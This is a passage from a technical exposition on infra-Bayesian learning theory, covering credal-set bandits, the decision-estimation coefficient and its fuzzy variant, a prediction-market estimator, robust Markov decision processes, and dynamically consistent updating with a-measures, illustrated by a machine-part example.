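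**Equations whose coefficients depend on the arm.** In the tractable case, the arm shifts the equations but does not change the outcome's coefficients. Kosoy and Pathak allow the constraint to be linear in the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome separately, so it can contain products of all three. They chain such equations, with arms and outcomes still restricted to balls, to force the outcome to contain products of three arm coordinates. The reward is then a cubic polynomial, and maximising it is at least as hard as finding the size of the largest clique in a graph. Each arm allows exactly one mean outcome, so the difficulty does not come from the worst case over outcomes.

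This example satisfies the conditions of Kosoy's general linear setting. The guarantee for imprecise UCB still holds there, but if the assumption about easy problems is true, no implementation can be fast on every such problem. Under that assumption, the guess in *linear infra bayesian bandits* holds in a useful special case but not in general.

Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy. In the last example, each hypothesis specifies a secret group U of k points out of n, and each arm is also a group of k points. The outcome is a graph, and the hypothesis requires every pair in U to be joined. The reward of an arm is the share of pairs in its group that are joined. A learner that knew U could play it and earn 1 in every round, so planning is trivial. But suppose nature shows the same graph in every round. If the graph contains a clique of k points, the hypothesis that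 specifies this clique is true, and a learner with low regret has to find it. The learner sees the whole graph after one round, so further data doesn't help and the only difficulty is computational.

### Checking whether a problem fits

A designer who wants to use these algorithms can go through the following checks.

| What to check | The problem fits if | Signs that it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
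| Arms | There are very many, and the hypotheses connect them | There are a few unrelated arms, for which Exp3 is simpler and has a stronger guarantee |
| Feedback | The learner sees a bounded vector of outcomes, and the reward is a known function of the arm and that vector | The learner sees only its reward |
| What the designer knows | An equation holds for the mean outcome whatever nature does | The only reliable knowledge is a lower limit on the reward |
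| Repetition | Playing the same arm again faces the same credal set | Earlier actions change what an arm can do later, so the problem needs states |
| Angle | Every hypothesis cuts well into the outcome set | A slight error in some equation would leave it with no possible outcome |
| Scale | A clear change in the outcome clearly violates the equations | One arm can be excellent while its close neighbours are nearly worthless |
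| Computation | Arms and outcomes fill balls, the reward is linear, and arms only shift the equations | Outcomes are shares of many categories, arms must obey many separate limits, or the arm changes the equations' coefficients |

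## Deciding whether a class of hypotheses can be learned

Imprecise UCB and the ellipsoid method work for hypotheses that are linear equations. For any other class, a designer would like to know whether low maximin regret is possible before looking for an algorithm that achieves it. Supervised learning has quantities that serve a similar purpose, such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measure how rich a class of predictors is and therefore how many examples a learner needs. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proposed a counterpart, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, for learners whose actions affect what they see. Appel and Kosoy then extended it to credal sets.

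### Models that the data barely distinguish

In the original theory, each hypothesis assigns one distribution over outcomes to each action, and one hypothesis is exactly true. An action may be an arm or a whole policy for an episode, so the theory covers both bandits and reinforcement learning.

A learner can go on acting on the wrong model only while its data fail to separate that model from the true one. The *Hellinger distance* D measures how easily data separate two distributions P and Q. For a finite number of outcomes y,

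D²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(y)·Q(y))

The squared distance D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. Foster's papers leave out a factor of one half, so their squared distances are twice as large. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, D² is about 0.005. For n independent observations, the squared distance becomes 1 − (1 − D²)ⁿ, which is 0.64 after 200 tosses. Two models whose squared distance is well below 1/T are therefore still hard to tell apart after T rounds.

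The coefficient is the regret per round that a learner cannot avoid among models this close together. The version from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, is

dec_ε(H, B) = min over p of max over h in H of { V_h − E_p[v_h(x)] : E_p[D²(B(x), h(x))] ≤ ε² }

Here B is a reference model, which one can think of as the learner's current best guess, and p is the learner's distribution over actions x. The expected reward of action x under model h is v_h(x), and V_h is the highest such reward. The constraint keeps only the models that would produce nearly the same data as B when the learner acts according to p. The learner can't tell which of these models is true, so a good p either does well under all of them or explores enough that few models satisfy the constraint. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_ε(H),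 is the value for the worst B.

Suppose each of A arms pays 1 with probability 1/2 under B, and each alternative model raises this to 1/2 + Δ on one arm. If the learner picks arms uniformly, the average squared distance between B and an alternative is about Δ²/(2A). The constraint therefore allows Δ up to about ε√(2A), and the learner loses nearly that much per round if it misses the better arm. Picking some arms more often doesn't help, because it makes a better arm among the others harder to detect. With ε = 1/√T, the loss over T rounds is of order √(AT), the usual rate for bandits.

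The coefficient also shows when a class cannot be learned. Suppose that either all N arms give reward 0, or one unknown arm gives reward 1 and the rest give 0. Let B be the model in which all arms give 0. Some arm has probability at most 1/N under p, so if ε² is at least 1/N, the constraint admits the model in which that arm gives 1. The unavoidable regret is then at least 1 − 1/N per round. With infinitely many arms, the same argument applies for every ε, so no number of rounds is enough to learn the class.

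Foster and colleagues proved in 2023 that, up to logarithmic factors, every algorithm has regret of at least T·dec_ε(H) on some model in the class, where ε is about 1/√T. They also gave an algorithm with an upper bound on regret of the same form, but with ε about √(Est/T), where Est measures how hard the model is to estimate and is at most the logarithm of the number of models. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the coefficient both limits what any learner can do and determines how much a good learner should explore.

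Est appears only in the upper bound, so the upper and lower bounds can differ substantially. For linear bandits in d dimensions, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order √(dT), while the true rate is d√T, ten times larger when d is 100. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) attributes the gap to lower-bound proofs that compare two models at a time and so miss the difficulty of estimating many parameters at once. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) cites results that the gap can be arbitrarily large and that the coefficient does not determine which stochastic bandits are learnable. It also proves that no combinatorial dimension fully determines this. The classical theory that Appel and Kosoy set out to extend was therefore already incomplete.

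### Three changes for credal sets

Appel and Kosoy keep the idea of finding the worst regret among hypotheses that could be mistaken for the current belief, but change how each part works.

They first change what it means for a hypothesis to resemble B. A hypothesis now allows a set of distributions, and data can count against it only by falling outside that set. The distance from one credal set K to another, L, is

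D(K → L) = max over P in K of min over Q in L of D(P, Q)

This is zero whenever K lies inside L. If B gives an arm a payment probability of 0.8 and a hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7, the distance from B to the hypothesis is zero, because 0.8 satisfies the guarantee. If B gave 0.6 instead, the squared distance would be about 0.0055. In the other direction, the squared distance from the hypothesis to a belief of 0.8 is 0.106, because the hypothesis also allows a payment probability of 1. That number would be misleading here, since an arm that pays 80% of the time is no evidence against a guarantee of 70%.

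The regret term also changes. In the classical formula, the learner's reward is v_h(x), which for a credal set becomes the worst case that h allows. But nature may not choose the worst case. If nature always plays the centre of the traffic-light triangle, the city loses nothing, although it never learns which hypothesis has the better guarantee. The classical regret term would still be at least 1/12 for every ε, because each hypothesis has a maximin value of 1/3 and no mixture of arms has a worst case above 1/4 under both. It would therefore suggest that the city must lose in proportion to T. Appel and Kosoy replace v_h(x) with v_B(x), the expected reward under the current belief. At the centre this is 1/3 for every arm, so the regret is zero. Whether v_B(x) matches the real reward then depends on the quality of the forecasts.

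The remaining change softens the cutoff at ε². The 2023 algorithm did not carry over well to credal sets, because Appel and Kosoy could not bound its regret under hypotheses that were too far from B to satisfy the constraint. Their *fuzzy* coefficient lets the opponent choose a weight for each hypothesis instead of a single hypothesis:

fdec_ε(H, B) = min over p of max over μ of { E_{μ,p}[V_h − v_B(x)] : E_{μ,p}[D²(B(x) → h(x))] ≤ ε² }

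The weights μ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. A hypothesis at squared distance 2ε² is too far away to receive a weight of 1, but it can receive 1/2, so half of its regret still counts.

In the hidden-arm example, suppose each of 100 hypotheses guarantees that a different one of 100 arms pays 1 and leaves the other arms unrestricted, while B predicts 0 everywhere. If the learner picks arms uniformly, every hypothesis is at an average squared distance of 1/100 from B. At ε² = 1/200, a hard cutoff excludes them all, so the coefficient for this B is 0. The fuzzy coefficient is 1/2. In general it is min(1, 100ε²), so it falls gradually as ε shrinks.

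This gives the learner a guarantee under every hypothesis. Let d_h be the average squared distance from B to h under the best p. Giving h the largest weight that the constraint allows shows that

V_h − E_p[v_B(x)] ≤ fdec_ε(H, B) × max(1, d_h/ε²)

If the learner's predicted reward is far below V_h, the learner must therefore be collecting evidence that separates its belief from h.

The fuzzy coefficient of a class is again the value for the worst B. Appel and Kosoy prove that letting B be a credal set for each action too would not raise the worst value.

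### From estimates to decisions

The *estimations-to-decisions* algorithm (E2D) splits learning into two tasks. An estimator forecasts the outcome of every action, and a decision rule uses the coefficient to balance reward against information. In round t:

1. The estimator supplies a belief B_t, based on the history so far.
2. The learner finds the distribution p_t that minimises the fuzzy coefficient for B_t over the hypotheses it has not yet discarded.
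3. It draws an action from p_t and observes the outcome.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose total squared distance from the beliefs so far exceeds a limit β.

Two numbers describe the estimator. Its *inaccuracy* β bounds the total squared distance from its beliefs to any true hypothesis over T rounds, averaged over each round's p_t. Its *optimism* α bounds the total amount by which predicted rewards exceed the expected rewards that nature actually provides. Each bound may fail with probability at most δ. If ε = √(β/T) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximin regret of E2D under every true hypothesis is at most

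2T · fdec_ε(H) + α + 2Tδ

The proof is short. In each round, the expected regret is

(V_h − predicted reward) + (predicted reward − actual expected reward)

The second part adds up to at most α. By the guarantee above, the first part in round t is at most the coefficient times (1 + d_t/ε²), where d_t is the squared distance from the belief to h in that round. Over T rounds, the d_t add up to at most β = Tε², so the first part adds up to at most 2T times the coefficient. The term 2Tδ covers the chance that one of the two bounds fails.

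### Why accurate beliefs can still be too optimistic

In the classical setting, a low β implies a low α, because a belief close to the true model also predicts its rewards well. This implication can fail with credal sets. In a toy case from Appel and Kosoy, a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm returns at least 0.7, the arm returns 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction has zero inaccuracy because 0.9 is at least 0.7 and so lies inside the credal set, but it exceeds the actual reward by 0.1 in every round.

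The error can lead to large losses. Suppose a second arm is known to always return 0.85. The maximin value is then 0.85, but a learner that trusts the prediction of 0.9 plays the first arm and loses 0.05 per round. After 10,000 rounds it has lost 500 without seeing anything that contradicts a hypothesis.

Averaging past outcomes does not solve this, because nature can change its behaviour. If an arm returns 1 for 500 rounds and 0 for the next 500, its running average falls only from 1 to 1/2 during the second half. The predictions in that half exceed the rewards by a total of about 347. This excess grows in proportion to T, which would make the E2D bound useless.

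### A prediction market as estimator

Appel and Kosoy's solution is the *robust universal estimator*, which works like a prediction market. It contains one bettor for each hypothesis, a pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, and a bettor with a uniform forecast, included only to prevent division by zero. The market chooses its forecast so that the bettors' gains and losses cancel whatever happens, which keeps their total wealth at 1. No bettor can then profit reliably for long, because its wealth would eventually exceed 1.

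For each action x, the forecast is the distribution Q that minimises

Σ w_h · 2D²(Q → h(x)) + w₀ · η · E_Q[r(x, y)]

where w_h is the wealth of the bettor for h, w₀ is the pessimist's wealth, and η is the size of the pessimist's stake. (The sum includes the uniform bettor.) The first term pulls the forecast towards the hypotheses with the most wealth, and the second pulls it towards low rewards. After outcome y, the bettor for h multiplies its wealth by

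√(Q_h(y)/Q(y)) + D²(Q → h(x))

where Q_h is the distribution in h(x) closest to Q. The pessimist multiplies its wealth by 1 + η × (predicted reward − actual reward).

Suppose a single arm pays 1 or 0, and the only hypothesis guarantees that it pays 1 with probability at least 0.7. The hypothesis's bettor and the pessimist each start with half the wealth, η is 0.1, and we ignore the uniform bettor. When the forecast probability of payment is above 0.7, the hypothesis's bettor has no effect, so the pessimist lowers the forecast. Below 0.7, the hypothesis's bettor raises the forecast while the pessimist lowers it, and the two effects balance at about 0.656.

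| | Wealth on the hypothesis | Pessimist's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After a payment | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| After no payment | 0.467 | 0.533 |

Both rows of results add up to 1. If the hypothesis is true, payments are common enough for its bettor to gain on average, and the forecast moves up towards 0.7. In the toy case, nothing would keep the forecast at 0.9, and if other bettors pushed it there, the pessimist would keep winning from them.

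The limits on wealth lead directly to the error bounds. With N hypotheses, each one's bettor starts with wealth 1/(2N), so its wealth can grow by a factor of at most 2N. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor's wealth tends to grow whenever the forecast is far from it, and Appel and Kosoy show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total inaccuracy ≤ ln(2N/δ)

This is close to the bound for Bayesian updating in the classical setting.

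The pessimist starts with almost half the wealth and can at most double it. Because ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for small z, its total winnings per unit staked are at most (ln 2)/η + ηT. The best stake is η = √(ln 2/T), which makes this 2√(T ln 2). Allowing for random noise in the rewards gives

total optimism ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, δ = 0.001, and the fuzzy coefficient is 3ε. The inaccuracy is at most 14.5, so ε is about 0.0038 and the coefficient term in the E2D bound is about 22,900. Optimism adds at most 5,400, and the chance of failure adds at most 2,000. So the regret is at most about 30,000, or 0.03 per round.

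For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many representative hypotheses and enlarge each one's credal sets slightly to include everything its close neighbours allow. The enlarged representative is then true whenever one of those neighbours is, so the market can run on the representatives alone. This method depends on hypotheses being sets, because an ordinary model would be false as soon as it was slightly wrong. If covering the class to precision ρ takes about (1/ρ)^d representatives, the inaccuracy is of order d log T.

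Appel and Kosoy cite several sources for the market idea, including *defensive forecasting*, in which a forecaster chooses probabilities that no known betting strategy can beat, and *Garrabrant induction*. Scott Garrabrant and co-authors developed Garrabrant induction to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Its probabilities are market prices set so that no trader from a very broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The robust universal estimator uses the same principle with a much smaller set of traders, who bet on the outcomes of actions.

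### What the coefficient settles

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has worst-case regret of at most order T^q for some q below 1. This *power-law learnability* is stricter than requiring average regret to tend to zero. Regret of order T/log T, for example, satisfies the weaker condition but not this one.

E2D learns a class if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and some estimator has errors α and β that grow no faster than T^c for some c < 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. Appel and Kosoy say that this fully characterises power-law learnability. That is right for classes whose hypotheses can be estimated efficiently, including every finite class with finitely many outcomes. For classes too rich to estimate efficiently, a small coefficient alone does not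 guarantee that E2D will work.

The actual rate is much less certain. This table ignores logarithms and the cost of estimation.

| Coefficient scales as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

Over a million rounds, the bounds in the middle row are about 32,000 and 1,000. The classical lower bound would have the same exponents as the upper bound in all three rows.

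The robust lower bound is weaker because its proof requires the learner's histories to be nearly the same whether nature follows the belief B or imitates it as closely as a hypothesis allows. The difference between these histories has to be small compared with the regret in the bound, so ε must be much smaller than 1/√T. In the middle row, ε has to be about 1/T, where the coefficient is much lower. Nothing suggests that learners can reach the lower rates, so the gap may come from the method of proof.

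### Linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes

For robust linear bandits, Kosoy's bound for imprecise UCB was of order

Z² · (1/S + 1) · R · √(WT)

up to logarithms, where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of equations, and S and R are the angle and scale parameters. Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z. They show that the fuzzy coefficient is at most of order (1/S + 1)·R·√(WZ)·ε, up to a logarithm, and that the inaccuracy is of order Z log T. Since ε is the square root of inaccuracy over T, it contributes another factor of √Z. With 20 unknown parameters, the new bound is about 20 times lower, apart from constants and logarithms. It also matches the classical rate for linear bandits, which is proportional to the dimension.

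The other application is to *robust Markov decision processes*, where each state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next reward and state, and nature may choose a different member at every step. Researchers often use such models to train an agent in a simulator and then protect it against small errors in the simulation, and they usually assume that each credal set is a ball around the simulator's distribution. Appel and Kosoy's agent has no simulator, so it must learn the credal sets from the environment it acts in while nature is choosing from them.

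One episode of H steps counts as one round, a policy counts as an action, and the observation is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Hindsight regret can grow exponentially with H in this setting, so the benchmark is the maximin value. Tian and colleagues had achieved regret of order T^(2/3) against it. For S states, A actions and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of order

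H√(S³AT)

up to logarithms. They assume that nature has some permitted way of behaving that keeps the expected total reward from any point in the episode to at most 1.

The full class of these processes is too large to estimate, so each hypothesis is replaced with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is. The simpler hypothesis specifies one recommended action for each state at each step and allows anything to happen after any other action. For the recommended action, it guarantees only that the immediate reward plus a score for the next state will be at least a certain amount on average. The score can be thought of as the reward still to come. This guarantee is enough to ensure that a learner with low regret under the simpler hypothesis also has low regret under the original. A learner can therefore do well without finding out most of what the original hypothesis implies about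 the environment.

The new bound grows more slowly with T than that of Tian and colleagues, but faster with the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, T must exceed 40 million episodes.

Liu and colleagues improved on this result in their second paper of 2026, proving a bound of order H^(3/2)·S·√(AT) for Markov games in which the learner does not see the opponent's actions. The factor for the number of states falls from S^(3/2) to S, and the bound holds against the stronger empirical Nash benchmark.

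None of these √T results comes with an efficient algorithm. In each round, E2D has to solve a minimax problem over all policies and all remaining hypotheses, and the general estimator keeps a separate bettor for each hypothesis or representative. The method of Liu and colleagues is also impractical for large games. Appel and Kosoy mention a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for zero-sum Markov games, but it needs to observe the opponent's actions, which makes little sense when the opponent stands for whatever the agent cannot model. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of √T times a polynomial in H, S and A without such observations. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner covers only a special case of linear bandits, but they suggest trying to extend their techniques to this setting.

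## Updating on observations without abandoning the plan

An agent with a single prior acts the same way whether it plans everything at the start or decides as it goes along. If a plan has the highest expected utility at the start, each part of it still does after the agent updates on its observations by Bayes' rule. With a credal set this can fail, as the machine part example shows.

The fault probability p was between 0.3 and 0.6. Replacing a sound part gave a loss of 1, leaving a faulty one gave a loss of 2, and the test was right with probability 0.6. The best plan was to always replace the part after signal 1 and replace it with probability 2/7 after signal 0. Its worst expected loss was 4/7, or about 0.571.

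### Updating each prior separately

The obvious way to update a credal set is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. After signal 0, a prior of p becomes

0.4p / (0.4p + 0.6(1 − p))

This is 0.22 at p = 0.3 and 0.5 at p = 0.6. Suppose the agent now solves its problem afresh with the interval from 0.22 to 0.5. The interval still contains 1/3, so the solution is the same as without the test. The agent replaces the part with probability 2/3, and its worst expected loss is 2/3. The planned probability of 2/7 now has a much higher worst expected loss of 0.857, which occurs if the part has an even chance of being faulty.

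After signal 1, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.69 and the agent replaces the part, as planned. It departs from the plan only after signal 0. With this departure, its expected loss, evaluated before the signal, is 0.8 if the part is sound and 0.267 if it is faulty, which gives 0.640 at p = 0.3. The test had improved the guarantee from 0.667 to 0.571, and re-optimising loses more than two thirds of that improvement.

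The reason becomes clear if we split the original plan's expected loss by signal.

| Expected loss of the original plan | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| From cases with signal 0 | 0.291 | 0.411 |
| From cases with signal 1 | 0.280 | 0.160 |
| Total | 0.571 | 0.571 |

The plan's response to signal 0 does worst if p is high, and its response to signal 1 does worst if p is low, so the two responses hedge each other, as the bets on red and black did. An agent that has seen signal 0 and considers only what can still happen ignores the second row, and therefore the hedge.

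Prior-by-prior updating also ignores how well each prior predicted the signal. Signal 0 had a probability of 0.54 under p = 0.3 and 0.48 under p = 0.6. Bayes' rule divides by these probabilities, and afterwards both priors count equally.

### Information that makes every bet look worse

In the machine-part example the test is worth having, since 0.640 is better than 0.667, but free information sometimes does harm. Suppose someone draws a ball from the second urn, where the share of red balls q is between 0.3 and 0.7, and also tosses a fair coin. The agent holds a bet that pays $100 on heads, which is worth $50. A friend who has seen both results then says whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the probability of heads is q, and if they don't, it is 1 − q. Either way, the probability now ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so the value of the bet falls from $50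 to $30.

Statisticians call this *dilation*. An agent that updates prior by prior would refuse to sell its bet for $40 before the friend speaks but agree to afterwards, whichever message it hears. The agent can foresee this, so it would pay the friend to keep quiet.

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein treated such results as evidence against the whole approach. They argued that if a theory explains Ellsberg's bets by ambiguity aversion, its agents must either reverse their own plans and avoid free information, or update in a way that depends on payoffs they can no longer receive, which resembles the sunk cost fallacy. Al-Najjar and Weinstein preferred to regard the choices in Ellsberg's bets as mistakes, in which people treat the urn like a real opponent and apply habits that serve them well against one.

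Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year with *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. An agent cannot in general have Ellsberg's preferences, carry out its own plans (*dynamic consistency*), and let its choices depend only on what can still happen (*consequentialism*), but giving up one of these need not be irrational. Siniscalchi's agent gives up dynamic consistency. Knowing this, it predicts what it will do after each signal and picks the best plan that it will follow. In the machine part example, this agent predicts that it will replace the part with probability 2/3, values the test at 0.640, and would accept an extra loss of up to 0.069 to be bound to the original plan. When such an agent avoids information, it gives up the benefits of that information to hold itself to a plan, as a person might leave a credit card at home to limit their spending.

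This answers the charge of incoherence, but it is less satisfying to a designer, who wants the guarantee of 0.571 and has no reason to build an agent that needs protection from its own later decisions.

### Storing the plan, or enlarging the set

A designer can make the agent carry out the plan it computed at the start. This is easier for a machine than for a person, and it is the right approach for one test with two results. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of tests. Twenty tests with two results each can produce more than a million different sequences of results, and the agent would need to decide what to do after every one of them before it saw the first result.

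In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed another solution, restricting the credal set so that the conflict cannot arise. Every joint distribution over signals and faults consists of a probability for each signal and a probability of a fault given each signal. A set is *rectangular* if it contains every combination of its members' parts, such as the signal probabilities from one member, the fault probability after signal 0 from another, and that after signal 1 from a third. Prior-by-prior updating is then dynamically consistent, because the worst case for each signal doesn't depend on the worst case for the other, so no plan can hedge between them.

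The set in the example is not rectangular, because a single p determines all the parts. Adding the missing combinations gives signal 0 a probability between 0.48 and 0.54, and lets the fault probabilities after the two signals vary separately over their intervals. The best plan for this larger set replaces the part with probability 2/3 after signal 0 and always after signal 1, and its worst expected loss is

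0.54 × 0.667 + 0.46 × 0.609 = 0.640

The agent's plan now matches what it chooses after seeing the signal, but only because it settles for 0.640 from the start. It must also consider distributions that it knows to be false. For example, one member of the enlarged set gives signal 0 a probability of 0.54, with fault probabilities of 0.5 after signal 0 and 0.39 after signal 1. Under that distribution, 45% of parts are faulty and the test detects only 40% of them, although the agent knows that the test detects 60%.

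Rectangular sets are reasonable where nature can choose separately at each step, as in the robust Markov decision processes of Appel and Kosoy. Rectangular sets poorly describe a single unknown quantity that stays the same throughout.

The test's accuracy may itself be uncertain. *Updating under Imprecise Information* (Lin 2024) considers an agent who has a set of information sources and does not know which of them produced the signal. Its central axiom is that the agent should choose an uncertain act over a sure payoff if every source in the set recommends doing so. The agent follows the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule before and after the signal, and the axiom yields a rule for updating the set of priors.

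### Weighting priors by the evidence

Prior-by-prior updating can also prevent an agent from learning. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung give an example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down a flight of stairs. One cupcake is broken if the stairs were ten feet high, and ten are broken if they were fifteen feet high. The client tolerates one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and check.

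| Utility | 1 broken | 10 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

A passer-by's report that the first 100 cupcakes are intact should make it less likely that ten are broken. But after conditioning on the report, the first hypothesis still assigns probability 1 to one broken cupcake, and the second still assigns probability 1 to ten. The set of possible numbers is still {1, 10}, and it would be the same if the passer-by had reported that the first 990 were intact.

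Halpern and Leung therefore weight each distribution by the probability it assigned to the evidence, divided by the highest probability any distribution assigned to it. (If the distributions already had unequal weights, they first multiply each probability by the distribution's old weight.) The report about the first 100 cupcakes has probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and about 0.347 under the second, so the weights are 1 and 0.385. The agent then multiplies the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and minimises the largest product.

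Without weights, continuing and going back each have a largest regret of 10,000, and checking has 4,999, so the robot checks. With weights, the largest regret of continuing falls to about 3,850 (0.385 × 10,000), while checking still has 4,999 because of the first hypothesis, so the robot continues. The order of the evidence makes no difference, and if the same distribution generates all the observations, the weights of the others shrink towards zero and the rule approaches expected utility. Another rule by Epstein and Schneider has a similar effect because it discards every distribution whose relative likelihood is at or below some threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold.

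Likelihood weighting relies on one stable distribution generating the observations. Halpern and Leung warn against it when, for example, somebody tosses a different coin in every round. The weights suit a fixed unknown, such as the height of the stairs, but they would mislead an agent if nature may choose afresh each time.

For the machine part, the weights are 1 for p = 0.3 and 0.889 for p = 0.6. Each state has an action with zero loss, so regret equals loss, and the rule replaces the part with probability 4/7 after signal 0. This is closer to the plan than 2/3, but still twice the planned probability. The weights account for how well each prior predicted the signal, which Bayes' rule discards, but they don't account for the losses after signal 1.

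### Taking the other signal into account

Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied rules that do this in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). To compare two acts after an observation, the agent asks how it would have ranked them under its original preferences if both had given the same results in every case that did not occur. Each rule assumes different results for those cases. The *pessimistic* rule assumes the best possible result, and is called pessimistic because the agent then views what it did observe as bad news.

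In the machine-part example, the best result after signal 1 is a loss of zero, so the agent minimises its worst-case expected loss from signal 0 alone, without dividing by the probability of the signal. This again gives a replacement probability of 4/7. For a special class of credal sets, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the pessimistic rule is equivalent to keeping only the priors that gave the observation its highest probability and conditioning those. The interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is not in this class. Keeping only the prior that makes signal 0 most probable, p = 0.3, would instead lead the agent to always leave the part in place after signal 0.

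In a 2007 paper, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let the agent update only some of its priors, chosen so that the original plan remains optimal. In this example, the agent can keep the priors from 0.3 to 3/7. After signal 0, these give fault probabilities from 0.22 to 1/3, and the planned replacement probability of 2/7 is then optimal. So is every other replacement probability up to 2/3, so the agent is willing to follow its plan but has no reason to prefer it. The choice of which priors to keep depends on the plan and the available acts as well as the evidence.

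### A-measures and the infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps every prior and records what happens to each of them. An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor, and b ≥ 0 is a constant offset. It gives a quantity f the value

λE_μ[f] + b

An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures, and its value for f is the lowest of its members' values for f. It is *crisp* when every λ is 1 and every b is 0, which makes it a credal set. Appel and Kosoy's general theory also allows measures with negative parts, provided the offset is large enough to compensate, but the update works without them.

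Suppose the agent observes an event. Let L be 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the total reward that the agent's plan would have earned on each history. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g])

The first part of the update keeps the weight that μ gave to histories that fit the observation, without scaling it back up to 1. The second part adds to the offset whatever the plan would have earned on the histories that don't fit.

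It takes one line to prove that this rule is dynamically consistent. If the agent now continues in a way that earns f, the updated a-measure gives this the value

λE_μ[Lf] + λE_μ[(1 − L)g] + b

which is the value that the original a-measure gave to the whole plan "earn f if the observation fits, and g if it does not". Every member keeps its value, so the minimum stays the same too, and the agent ranks its options exactly as it did at the start. A final step subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so that the quantity 0 has value 0 and the quantity 1 has value 1. This doesn't affect the ranking. For a set with one distribution, the result is Bayes' rule.

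In the example we have losses instead of rewards, so the worst member is the one with the highest value. After signal 0, the two ends of the interval become these a-measures:

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "faulty" | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Weight on "sound" | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Offset (expected loss from signal 1) | 0.28 | 0.16 |

If the agent replaces the part with probability w, it loses 2(1 − w) on average when the part is faulty and w when it is sound. The two values are therefore

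p = 0.3: 0.24(1 − w) + 0.42w + 0.28 = 0.52 + 0.18w

p = 0.6: 0.48(1 − w) + 0.24w + 0.16 = 0.64 − 0.24w

The first line rises with w and the second falls, so their maximum is smallest where they cross, at 0.42w = 0.12. This gives w = 2/7 and a value of 0.571, as planned. The other priors in the interval lie between these two and never give a higher value. Dropping the offsets from both lines would give 4/7, and also scaling the weights up to 1 would give 2/3.

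| Rule for updating after signal 0 | Probability of replacing the part | Worst expected loss from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 2/3 | 0.640 |
| Only the likeliest prior | 0 | 0.640 |
| Likelihood weights, or the pessimistic rule | 4/7 | 0.623 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 2/7 | 0.571 |

With the same bookkeeping, the friend's message about the coin and the ball no longer does harm. If the share of red is q, the two messages contribute 50q and 50(1 − q) dollars to the value of the bet on heads. After either message, the offset adds the other term, so the bet is still worth $50.

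The update leads to the same choices as the member of Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 family of update rules that fills in the unobserved cases with the agent's own plan. A-measures add a way to store the result and update it again. Because the update is linear, it never increases the number of corners of a set that has finitely many, so a program has to track only the corners.

The choice of g can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one distribution gave the evidence probability 0.5 while another gave it 0.01. If g is 0, the second distribution is worth at most 0.01 whatever the agent does, so it will nearly always be the worst case, even though the evidence counts heavily against it. If g is 1, the second is worth at least 0.99, and the first is almost always the worst case. In a small simulation of this kind in *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, setting g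 to 1 sharply raises the value of a prior that had explained the observation badly, so that prior has less influence on a worst-case agent.

### The cost of remembering the plan

The agent's choice after signal 0 now depends on payoffs it can no longer receive. Suppose a supplier refunds half the price of a sound part that the agent replaced after signal 1. An agent that has seen signal 0 can't receive this refund, but the refund still lowers the offsets to 0.14 and 0.08 and raises the best w after signal 0 from 2/7 to 3/7. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this dependence on lost payoffs. In Siniscalchi's terms, infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism.

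The defence is that the refund changes how well the other half of the plan hedges this half, and the guarantee is for the plan as a whole. Regret bounds are also guarantees made before the first round, which is a good reason to keep evaluating an algorithm designed to meet one from that starting point. This will not persuade someone who cares only about the part of the plan in front of them, and the mathematics does not require them to accept it.

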